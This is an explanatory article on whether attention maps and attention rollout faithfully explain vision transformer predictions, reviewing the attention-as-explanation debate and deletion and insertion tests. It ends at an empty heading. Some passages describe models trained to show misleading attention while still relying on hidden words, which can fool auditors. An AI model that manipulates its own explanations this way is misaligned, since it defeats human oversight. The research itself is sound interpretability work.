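# Do attention maps explain what vision transformers predict? Rollout, layer skipping and the evidence

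## How a vision transformer classifies an image and what its attention maps record

A vision transformer is a neural network that divides an image into small square patches and passes information between them through attention, an operation that computes how much each patch takes from every other. The resulting weights are easy to save and overlay on the image as a heat map, with larger weights shown brighter. People who build or audit these networks often present this map as the reason for a prediction, for example that the network labelled an X-ray "pneumonia" because of the bright region in the left lung. Researchers have disputed for years whether attention weights can support that interpretation. That depends on what the weights record and how much of the network's computation they leave out.

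### From pixels to a label

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, then the standard network for text, to images with as few changes as possible. In the name of their ViT-B/16 model, "B" stands for base, the smallest of three sizes, and "16" is the width of a patch in pixels. The model processes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as follows.

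The model cuts the photograph into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch is 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns these numbers into a vector, also of length 768, and the model adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The sum is a patch token, which represents that patch throughout the model's layers. The model also puts a class token (usually written CLS) in front of the 196 patch tokens, for a total of 197. The class token is a vector that doesn't represent any patch and starts out the same for every image.

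The tokens pass through 12 layers, each of which replaces the 197 vectors with 197 updated ones of the same length. After the last layer the classification head, a single linear map, takes the class token's normalised vector and nothing else. It produces one score per class, which means 1,000 scores for ImageNet, the usual benchmark of labelled photographs, and the highest score gives the label. The final patch tokens go unused. Anything the patches contribute therefore has to reach the class token inside the layers, and attention is the only step in a layer that moves information from one token to another. Hence the appeal of looking at attention. (A vision transformer can also do without a class token and average its patch tokens at the end. Dosovitskiy and colleagues got similar accuracy that way once they changed the learning rate.)

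### Inside one layer

Let Z be the table of tokens that enters a layer, with one row per token. The layer first normalises each row: it shifts and rescales the 768 numbers to mean zero and standard deviation one, then applies a learned scale and offset. Call the result X. Attention then runs in 12 parallel heads, each with its own learned matrices, which turn X into queries Q, keys K and values V. Each of these has d = 64 numbers per token. The head computes

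```
A = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d)
```

The entry in row i, column j of QKᵀ is the dot product of token i's query with token j's key. The softmax exponentiates every entry, then divides each by the sum of its row. The result is the attention matrix A, a 197 × 197 matrix with no negative entries, in which each row sums to one. The entries in row i are the weights token i gives to every token, including itself.

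What a token takes is the values. Each head multiplies A by V and then by its slice W of the output projection, a learned matrix that turns 64 numbers back into 768. The layer adds up the heads and finishes with an MLP, a small two-layer network that expands each token to 3,072 numbers and shrinks it again:

```
Z′ = Z  + Σₕ Aₕ Vₕ Wₕ
Z″ = Z′ + MLP(normalise(Z′))
```

The standalone terms Z and Z′ on the right-hand side are the residual connections, which add each step's input to its output. An attention map contains only a small part of this computation.

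| Part of the computation | What it does | Does an attention map show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | Set the weights | Only through the weights |
| Attention matrix A | Divides up what each token takes | Yes |
| Values V | Hold the content that tokens pass on | No |
| Output projection W | Turns a head's result into a change to the token | No |
| Residual connection | Carries the old vector forward | No |
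| Normalisation | Rescales each vector | Only through the weights |
| MLP | Transforms each token on its own | No |
| Classification head | Turns the class token into class scores | No |

*An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026), a mathematical study of products of attention matrices, explicitly restricts its model to the token-mixing part of a layer, the only part that behaves like an attention matrix. Its results do not certify the complete computation.

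### A large weight can carry almost nothing

Suppose the class token takes from just two patches, with weight 0.9 on patch 1 and 0.1 on patch 2. Suppose also that, after the output projection, patch 1's value vector is (0.01, 0) and patch 2's is (0, 2). The update to the class token is

```
0.9 · (0.01, 0) + 0.1 · (0, 2) = (0.009, 0.2)
```

In a heat map of the attention weights, patch 1 appears nine times as strong as patch 2, but patch 2 changes the class token about 22 times as much.

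The 0.9 weight affects the update only by limiting patch 2's weight to 0.1. If patch 2 had a weight of 1, the update would be (0, 2), ten times larger in that direction. The softmax makes every row sum to one, so even a head that adds little on a given image must distribute a total weight of one across the tokens. Weight placed on a token with a near-zero value vector adds almost nothing to the update.

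The example follows an argument in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020), which reports the pattern in BERT, a language model that also has 12 layers of 12 heads. Over 992 sequences from Wikipedia, the separator token that marks the end of a paragraph received very large weights, but the weighted vectors it passed on were short. Larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors for that token (a rank correlation of −0.69), but weight and vector length were nearly unrelated for ordinary words (−0.06). These figures come from a text model, though the formula that allows the effect is the same in ViT-B/16.

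Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) also proved, in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, that different attention matrices can produce exactly the same output when a sequence has more tokens than a head has value dimensions. ViT-B/16 meets this condition. Each head computes weighted sums of 197 vectors in a space of at most 64 dimensions, which leaves at least 197 − 64 − 1 = 132 independent directions in which a row of weights could shift, while still summing to one, without changing the result. The network does compute one particular row, so the weights are not arbitrary, but some of the pattern in a heat map may have no effect on later computation.

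The residual connection matters at least as much as the values. In a second study of BERT, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) estimated what share of a token's updated vector comes from other tokens. The share averaged 97.1% when they used attention weights alone. It fell to 22.3% when they measured the lengths of the actual vectors and counted the residual connection, and to 18.8% when they also included normalisation. They left out the MLP. BERT normalises after the residual addition and ViT normalises before it, so the drop from 22.3% to 18.8% may not carry over to ViT.

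In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared the length of the vector on the residual path with the length of what attention or the MLP adds to it. In the first half of ViT-B/16, the class token passes mostly unchanged along the residual path, while attention and the MLP change the patch tokens a good deal. This reverses in the second half, where the class token changes and the patch tokens mostly persist. An early-layer map of the class token's row can therefore look as vivid as a late one even though it describes a much smaller change.

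### From a row of weights to a heat map

One image produces 144 attention matrices (12 layers times 12 heads) containing about 5.6 million weights, but a heat map displays only 196 numbers, so drawing one requires choosing which weights to use. The common choice is the class token's row in the last layer. This choice makes sense because the other 196 rows in that layer update patch tokens that the classification head ignores, so those rows cannot affect the label. Averaging the class token's row over the 12 heads leaves 197 weights.

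The next step is to drop the class token's weight on itself, which corresponds to no place in the image, and arrange the remaining 196 weights in a 14 by 14 grid. Interpolation then enlarges the grid to 224 by 224 pixels. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes the same conversion for final-layer patch embeddings, using bilinear interpolation. The smooth outlines in the finished picture come from interpolation, because the weights contain no detail finer than 16 by 16 pixels.

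The colour scale can mislead too. If the class token puts 0.8 of its weight on itself, all the patches together share 0.2, but a scale that runs from the smallest patch weight to the largest hides this. The row also doesn't refer to any class, so the map for a photograph of a dog beside a cat is the same whether the question is "why dog?" or "why cat?". Some published maps combine all the layers instead of taking one. Those in the paper by Dosovitskiy and colleagues use attention rollout, which multiplies the layers' matrices together.

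### Why a late patch token is more than its patch

Before the first layer, the token for patch 40 depends only on patch 40. After that layer it includes values from every token, so it depends at least slightly on the whole image. Each later layer combines these already mixed tokens again, a process called token mixing. For example, patch 40 might show empty sky, but its token might pick up information from a bird's wing at patch 120 in layer 3. If the class token then puts a large weight on patch 40 in layer 12, the heat map highlights the sky because the class token used that patch's token, even though the information came from the pixels showing the wing.

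Brunner and colleagues estimated how much mixing occurs in a trained BERT using gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in each input word changes a given token. A token's own word accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total influence after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. Their sentences averaged 58 tokens, so an equal split would give each word under 2%. After the last layer, a token's own word was still the largest single contributor for about 70% of tokens.

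Tokens in vision transformers also stay tied to their own positions in the image. *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (2023) maps the image area that influences a patch token in ViT-B and finds that the influence comes mainly from the token's own patch and only slightly from the rest of the image. Raghu and colleagues found that this area becomes much more global midway through the network but still has a strong centre, which they attribute to the residual connections.

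The last layer seems to differ from the earlier ones. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) took the classification head of ViT-B/16, which was trained on the class token, and applied it unchanged to single patch tokens after layer 12. Averaged over patch positions, it classified 75.75% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, against 84.20% for the class token. A corner patch of 256 pixels doesn't contain enough information for that accuracy, so the final patch tokens must hold information from across the image. In a second experiment, they kept the class token separate from the patches until layer 12, and the model still reached 78.61%. Most of the information used for classification can therefore reach the class token in the last layer alone.

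Ghiasi and colleagues present this as a sharp contrast with Raghu and colleagues, who had found that a final patch token still resembles its own input patch more than it resembles most other patches. The two findings probably conflict less than they seem to, because Raghu's test detects traces of position, Ghiasi's detects class information, and a vector of 768 numbers can hold both.

The attention in layer 12 takes its values from the tokens that leave layer 11, before the final round of mixing. Ghiasi and colleagues found that features up to that point are still tied to their regions of the image, so a heat map of the class token's attention row in the last layer can reasonably be read as showing locations in the image. Exceptions include high-norm tokens, which are often background patches that a model reuses to store global information.

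Methods that start from the final patch tokens have a weaker basis for locating the input region behind a prediction. In *SAP-ViT*, Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026) built a medical classifier that predicts directly from those tokens, and concluded that an influential token's location may not match the input region responsible. They added a separate module to trace such tokens back to input patches, but describe its results as approximate. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) redesigned the network itself to keep the influences of patches separate, which somewhat reduced performance.

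### Attribution maps, faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution map gives every patch a score meant to measure how much the patch contributed to the output. A grid of attention weights becomes an attribution map only when someone presents the weights as measuring that contribution, a claim that can be wrong.

An explanation can also be persuasive but wrong, so *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for separating faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind the model's prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a map that highlights the hull is plausible but unfaithful. A map that highlights the water is faithful, even though it looks wrong to people.

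Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility, since a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. They imagine a system for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights are unrelated to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, and they call for measuring faithfulness by degree instead of treating it as all or nothing. This is hard because nobody can observe the model's reasoning process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that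 researchers rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary between models and tasks.

### Three meanings of "skip"

"Skip" has three unrelated meanings in the literature. The first is in "skip connection", another name for the residual connection, which is part of the model and operates on every image. Both Rola and Raghu et al. use the word this way.

In work on explanations, layer skipping means leaving some layers out when calculating the map, while the model still runs all of them unchanged. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) recommends leaving out the first few layers, and *FocusViT* (2026) uses "layer-skipping" to mean adaptively choosing which layers to include in the explanation.

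Efficiency researchers use nearly the same words for models that bypass some of their own layers to save computation. *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference* (2026) lists two such vision models, SkipNet and BlockDrop, which learn which blocks to bypass for each input. *Think-at-Hard* (2025) defines layer skipping as a way to speed up language models. These systems use fewer layers to make the prediction itself, and they do so for speed, which is unrelated to whether a heat map is faithful.

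## What an attention map must do to count as an explanation

An attention map that suits one purpose may not suit another, so anyone drawing one should first decide what it has to establish. A developer debugging one head may only want to know where its weights fall. A hospital that suspects its pneumonia classifier of relying on the lettering in the corner of an X-ray needs to know whether the prediction would change without that lettering. A doctor who asks why the classifier answered "pneumonia" rather than "tuberculosis" needs a map that depends on both diagnoses. People call all of these explanations, and a dispute about attention that began in 2019, mostly over text classifiers, was partly about which of them the word should cover.

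### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights largely fail to explain predictions. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text forwards and backwards and produces one vector hₜ per word. One attention layer then gives each word a weight αₜ, and the classifier receives nothing but the weighted sum:

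```
prediction = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜ hₜ)
```

θ stands for the classifier's learned weights, and σ converts the result into a probability. On ten datasets, including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries, they checked two properties they expected an explanation to have. The attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different attention weights should produce a different prediction.

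To check agreement, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient score and by leave-one-out score. The gradient score measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word, and the leave-one-out score is the change in output after deleting the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. For IMDb film reviews, τ averaged about 0.44 between attention and gradients and 0.34 between attention and leave-one-out scores. For newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, agreement with gradients fell to 0.07 in one class and 0.21 in the other. Agreement with gradients was much higher, between 0.50 and 0.79, in a simpler model whose word vectors do not depend on the neighbouring words.

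Low agreement between two rankings does not by itself show which one is wrong. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. But Jain and Wallace also found that attention was the outlier among the measures they compared, since gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed better with each other than either did with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average.

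To test the effect of different weights, they kept a trained model's word vectors fixed, shuffled the weights among the words 100 times per text, and took the median change in the output. On many texts this change was small even though one word had held most of the weight. An exception was when the model had inferred from a discharge summary that the patient was diabetic. Shuffling then changed the output a great deal, probably because a few words in such a summary are enough to establish the diagnosis.

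For each text, they then searched for the weights that differed most from the original while keeping the output within 0.01 of it (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.69, when the two sets fall on entirely different words. The search often came close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model gave the review the same 0.01 probability of being positive. Jain and Wallace concluded that a heat map highlighting "waste" is misleading, since one highlighting "was" would fit the prediction equally well. They conceded that the model's own attention layer might be unlikely to produce such weights.

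### Removing the items with the largest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding standard. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank how important the vectors entering the attention layer are to the prediction, regardless of which words those vectors came from. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and ran the classifier again. Their models sorted reviews by rating and questions by topic, with five or ten classes.

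Serrano and Smith studied recurrent models whose final attention layer weights whole sentences. Removing the sentence with the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, but it changed the decision in only about 9 to 14% of test documents. This surprised them because these models typically weigh ten sentences or fewer. Redundancy is probably part of the reason. If three sentences each mention football, the model can still classify the document as "sports" without any one of them, so an unchanged decision does not prove that the removed sentence was unused.

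They therefore also removed items cumulatively, starting from the top of a ranking, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the attention ranking with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the texts on which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models with no such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients, or better. This difference matters for vision transformers because their mixing starts in the first layer.

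### The reply: *an* explanation or *the* explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A trained model computes its weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace overwrote those weights one text at a time, so they never showed that any single model would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also distinguished *an* explanation from *the* explanation. An average IMDb review has 179 words and the output is one number, so many weightings will give that number, but their existence does not make the weighting the model computed a false explanation.

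Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether these tasks need attention at all by training a version of each model with its attention weights frozen at uniform, so that every word's vector counted equally. Scores on two news datasets hardly fell, so they dropped both as test cases, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". If a model does almost as well without learned attention weights, we should expect shuffling them to change little.

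Their main experiment was an adversary that had to work across a whole dataset. They trained a second model to reproduce the first model's predictions while moving its attention away from the first model's:

```
loss = TVD(ŷ₂, ŷ₁) − λ · KL(α₂ ‖ α₁)
```

TVD, the total variation distance, measures how much the predictions differ. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the attention weights differ, and λ sets how strongly training rewards that difference. Training did produce such adversaries. On IMDb, one had attention weights with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.405 from the original's and an F1 score (which combines precision and recall; 1 is perfect) of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. A larger λ raised the divergence to 0.615 and left F1 at 0.905. A single model can therefore combine ordinary predictions with very different attention weights, although Jain and Wallace's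 text-by-text search had made this look easier than it is.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the adversary's weights were as useful as the original ones. They imposed each set of weights on a small MLP that processes each word without its neighbours, then trained and tested it. The table gives F1 scores for the recurrent model (LSTM) and the MLP.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, uniform weights | MLP, uniform weights | MLP, LSTM's learned weights | MLP, adversary's weights |
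|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The learned weights helped the MLP on all four tasks, while the adversary's weights did worse than uniform ones on both sets of film reviews. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary training teaches the attention layer something real about which words matter. That seems right, but it concerns the task more than the model. If weights help a second network, they mark words that are informative about the label, but the first network may not have depended on those words. The adversary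 also gives auditors reason for caution, because its predictions look normal and a heat map would display its weights accurately, yet on film reviews those weights are a worse guide to the label than uniform ones.

### Why use attention when input attribution exists?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone would use attention to explain a prediction. Most papers in the dispute are about which input words mattered for a prediction, and their implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Input attribution methods address that question directly. Gradient and relevance methods follow the whole path from the input to the output score, and occlusion methods erase part of the input and record what happens. Attention weights describe a single point on the path, where the vectors may already contain information from other words. Convenience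 is a weak reason to prefer attention, because a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers validate attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves.

Pruthi and colleagues developed a training method that lowers a model's attention on a chosen set of words while the model demonstrably still relies on them. Anyone auditing a model that somebody else trained therefore can't treat a pale region in a heat map as evidence that the model ignored it.

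Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that input attribution has problems too. Some methods give unintuitive results, and erasing a word can create an input unlike anything in the training data, so the output may drop because the input is strange rather than because the word was important. Bastings and Filippova also accept attention for other goals, such as studying what a particular head does. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists attempts by other researchers to repair attention itself through guided training, sparser weights and word-level training objectives. These changes produce a different model, so they don't help someone who has to explain one already in use.

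### Testing the arguments on a vision transformer

Most of these experiments used recurrent text models with one attention layer, and Serrano and Smith say that multi-head attention and self-attention could behave differently. ViT-B/16 has 144 attention matrices and a residual connection around every attention step, so each argument needs to be checked again for vision transformers.

Jain and Wallace's shuffling test has a close counterpart only in the last layer. Changing the attention weights in layer 3 also changes the tokens from which layer 4 computes its queries and keys, so a researcher can't alter those weights while holding the later layers fixed. In layer 12, the researcher can shuffle the class token's row in each head without affecting earlier layers. But if the prediction stays the same, the residual connection could explain why, because it carries forward what the class token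 collected in layers 1 to 11. That explanation isn't available for the recurrent models. The test would therefore show only that the class token's attention row in layer 12 was unnecessary for this image, not that attention as a whole was.

Alternative attention weights almost certainly exist, since the proof by Brunner and colleagues implies that many different rows give a ViT-B/16 head exactly the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies, because finding another row for one image is much easier than finding queries and keys that would produce such rows for every image.

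The opposite pattern, nearly equal attention with different outcomes, also occurs in transformers. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies a language model that is told not to use a certain word and sometimes uses it anyway. On the prompts where most failures happened, the average attention weight on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it complied, and the weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. Averaging over heads and layers could hide differences in individual heads, but many published heat maps show the same kind of average.

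Serrano and Smith's result about mixing is more worrying for vision transformers. Eleven rounds of mixing precede the last layer, so one would expect its weights to be a poor guide to the input patches. Ghiasi and colleagues found evidence that features stay tied to their regions until the last layer, which suggests the problem is milder than it could be. Their evidence is one reason to measure the loss of location rather than assume it.

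Bastings and Filippova's question is, if anything, harder to answer for vision transformers. A recurrent classifier had one set of attention weights to display. In ViT-B/16, someone must choose a layer and a way of combining heads before there is a map, whereas the gradient of a class score with respect to the image requires no such choice. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, still defend attention in vision transformers as *an* explanation, provided that a statistical filter removes the noisy weights. They test their maps partly against recordings of where people looked in the images, but agreement with human gaze is evidence only of plausibility.

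### Interventions on attention in vision transformers

Experiments that change a vision transformer's attention are better evidence here than analogies with text. Ghiasi and colleagues kept the class token separate from the patches until layer 12, and the model retained most of its accuracy. A vivid map of the class token's row in layer 6 may therefore show attention that could be removed without changing the predicted label.

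In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) moved attention patterns from one network to another. The teacher was a ViT-L, a larger model with 24 layers of 16 heads, trained without labels to reconstruct hidden parts of images, and the student was an untrained network of the same size. In attention copy, the teacher processes each image and its attention matrices replace the student's, while the student learns everything else (values, projections, MLPs and classification head) from scratch. In attention distillation, the student computes its own attention, and an extra term in the training loss penalises differences from the teacher's.

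A student trained on ImageNet without any transfer reached 83.0% accuracy. Copying the teacher's attention raised this to 85.1%, and distilling it raised accuracy to 85.7%, the same as fine-tuning all of the teacher's weights. Copying attention from an untrained teacher lowered accuracy to 72.7%. Attention patterns therefore make a difference in this model, unlike in the news classifiers that Wiegreffe and Pinter set aside. Still, 72.7% on 1,000 classes is high for a network with untrained attention, which shows how much the other components can compensate. Patterns from later layers helped more than those from early ones, and the benefit roughly levelled off once Li and colleagues had copied the last 15 of the 24 layers.

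These results concern what attention contributes to learning, averaged over a dataset. They do not show that the bright patches in one image's heat map caused that image's label, and two details count against that reading. The students' internal features resembled those of the fine-tuned teacher no more than an independently trained network's features did, so models with the same attention can process the tokens they combine quite differently. The copied patterns also came from a teacher trained without labels. Li and colleagues used this teacher both for students that classify ImageNet objects and for students that classify iNaturalist species. With attention copy, both students have identical attention maps for a given photograph but predict from different sets of labels, so the map cannot contain the reason for either prediction.

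The benefit of transfer is also less general than it first appeared. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, tried 20 teachers from 11 model families. Transfer helped with seven families. With the other four, which include the widely used DINOv2 and CLIP, it made results up to 5.1 percentage points worse than no transfer. Their version of copying, unlike Li and colleagues', freezes the teacher's projection weights inside the student, but distillation failed for the same four families. Transfer from these families became beneficial when Qin and colleagues gave the student the parts of its teacher's architecture that it lacked, such as DINOv2's learned rescaling of each layer's output. The same attention pattern can thus be useful in one network and harmful in another, depending on the computation around it.

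Qin and colleagues also checked whether the successful teachers had better-looking maps by scoring how well each teacher's last-layer attention located the labelled object. Transfer worked with DINO (79.9%) and DeiT (51.6%) but failed with DINOv2 (69.8%) and CLIP (68.9%). So a map that outlines the object well doesn't indicate that its attention pattern will work in another network.

In all the transfer experiments, the student could adapt to the imposed attention during training. Explaining a single prediction requires changing something in a trained model while keeping its other weights fixed, as Jain and Wallace did and as Ghiasi and colleagues did for the class token.

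### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is that the map shows where information was routed. For one head in one layer, raw attention supports this almost by definition, provided "routed" refers to the weights and not to how much content passed along, which also depends on the value vectors. *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) claims no more than this. It combines attention across the layers of transformers that predict age from metabolic measurements, calls the result a diagnostic of propagation, and declines to treat it as a causal or faithful explanation because it omits so much of each layer's computation. Such a diagnostic may be enough for the developer who is debugging a head.

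A stronger claim is that the map shows which patches the output depended on. The hospital needs this claim, and attention weights alone cannot establish it. It concerns what would happen if a patch were different, so it needs a reference to compare the patch with. Sarpong and Commey stress that an attribution score has meaning only relative to such a reference. Painting the lettering on the X-ray black, blurring it and replacing it with the average colour are three different comparisons and can give different answers. Deletion and insertion tests check claims of this kind by changing patches and recording the output.

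The strongest claim is that the map shows why the predicted class won over another. Suppose a model gives a photograph a score of 9 for "husky" and 8 for "malamute". Covering the snow changes the scores to 6 and 8, and covering the dog's fur changes them to 6 and 5. The husky score falls by three points in both cases, but only the snow explains why "husky" beat "malamute", because "husky" still wins by a point when the fur is covered. The class token's attention row is the same for both breeds, so it cannot show why one scored higher. Ayyar and colleagues make their maps class-specific by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient for a chosen class, but a map for "husky" alone could still highlight snow and fur equally. To show why "husky" won, the map has to explain the difference between the two scores.

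## How to test a map against the model

Testers can find out whether a prediction depended on a patch by removing the patch and running the model again. Most tests of attention maps repeat this in the order the map ranks the patches, then reduce the results to one number. That number also depends on how testers remove patches and which output they record, so two papers can report different scores for the same map on the same model.

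### Deletion and insertion on four patches

The two most common tests, deletion and insertion, come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). In deletion, the tester removes patches one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the probability of a chosen class after each removal. If the map ranks the patches well, the probability falls early and the area under the probability curve is small.

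Suppose an image has four patches, A to D, and the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.90. Map 1 ranks the patches A, B, C, D, and map 2 ranks them in the opposite order.

| Patches removed | Map 1: probability of "dog" | Map 2: probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Each removal takes away a quarter of the image, so the trapezoid rule gives these areas:

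```
map 1:  0.25 × (0.90/2 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.02/2) = 0.315
map 2:  0.25 × (0.90/2 + 0.85 + 0.70 + 0.30 + 0.02/2) = 0.578
```

Map 1 has the smaller area, so it is the better guide to what the model depended on.

In insertion, the tester starts from an empty image and adds patches, highest-ranked first, so a larger area is better. If both tests remove patches in the same way, an insertion curve is the deletion curve of the reversed ranking, read from right to left, so the example needs no new measurements. With map 1, the tester adds A first, and the probability with only A present is 0.30, which is the value in map 2's column after D, C and B are removed. Adding B, C and D in turn raises the probability to 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90, for an area of 0.578. Map 2's area is 0.315.

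An older score, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averages the drop in the model's output instead of the output itself. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, defined it for L removals as

```
AOPC = 1/(L+1) · Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [ p(original) − p(after k removals) ]
```

and averaged the result over all test images. Map 1 scores (0 + 0.40 + 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.88) / 5 = 0.556 and map 2 scores 0.346, and here higher is better. Samek and colleagues stopped after replacing 15.7% of each image, since they cared only about the order of the most relevant regions. Later papers often continue to 100%. The stopping point changes the value a great deal (after a single removal, map 1's AOPC is only 0.20), so AOPC values from different papers are rarely comparable.

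A tester can also remove the least important patches first, and the probability should then stay high for as long as possible. The least-important-first area minus the most-important-first area gives a gap that reflects both ends of the ranking. The gap is 0.578 − 0.315 = 0.263 for map 1 and −0.263 for map 2, and it should average zero for a random order. Su and Luo (2026) call this gap "faithfulness" in *What Helps—and What Hurts* and compute it by setting the 196 patches of an image to zero one by one.

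### What replaces a removed patch

Convolutional networks, an older kind of image model, need a complete grid of pixels, so the tester has to fill in any removed patch. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion, because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion they started from a blurred copy of the image, because patches pasted onto a plain canvas can form misleading shapes. An oval group of patches, for example, might lead the classifier to predict "balloon". Because the two fills differ, the insertion and deletion curves no longer mirror each other.

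Blacking out part of an image can affect a model's prediction more than the loss of the covered content does. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out random patches of ImageNet photographs and found that the predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, drifted towards "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". With a quarter of the image blacked out, most predictions had little to do with the picture. They also tested maps made with LIME, which scores patches by fitting a linear model to the predictions on many masked copies of an image. Removing the top patches of ResNet-50's own LIME map changed its predictions about as quickly as removing random patches, because the test mostly measured the network's response to black squares.

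Vision transformers allow cleaner removal. Once the model has turned the patches into tokens and added their positions, the tester can drop some tokens and pass on the rest with their original positions. Attention masking has the same effect. In every layer, the tester sets the removed tokens' scores to a large negative number before the softmax, which gives them zero weight. When Jain and colleagues dropped tokens from ViT-S, a small vision transformer, it mostly kept its prediction or moved to a related class, and its own LIME map now clearly beat a random one. Blacking out patches harmed ViT-S less than it harmed ResNet-50, but more than dropping tokens did.

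Blacking out a patch and dropping its token can give different results. In an X-ray, much of the background is already black, so blacking out a black patch changes nothing, even if the model relies on that patch's token. High-norm tokens are the obvious example, because they store global information as well as the patch's content. Dropping one removes both, so a fall in probability shows that the model needed the token but not that it needed those pixels.

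Researchers disagree about whether the model needs extra training before such a test. Jain and colleagues found that a ViT-S trained with half its patches missing behaved much like the original, and concluded that retraining was unnecessary. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, found that most ways of removing patches worked well while less than 25% of the image was missing. Beyond 25%, predictions moved further from those for the full image as more patches were removed, unless the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on partly masked images. A deletion curve runs until nothing is left, so most of it lies beyond 25%. Fine-tuning therefore seems safer for a full curve, although it means testing a slightly different model from the one in use.

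Retraining has another problem, because the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier only on masks showing which pixels an attribution method had selected in small photographs from ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full images. A model retrained on masked images can learn to infer the class from the mask's shape. Dropping tokens doesn't prevent this, because the positions of the remaining tokens show where the gaps are.

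Rong and colleagues filled each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask hard to detect. They ranked eight attribution methods by removing the most important pixels first, and again by removing the least important first. With a fixed fill colour and no retraining, the two rankings were unrelated (rank correlation 0.01), but the new fill raised the correlation to 0.58. Some disagreement between the two orders may still be legitimate. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) points out that when the selected features are scattered over the image, the remaining features still contain information about the class in either order.

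### Why a random map does well on insertion

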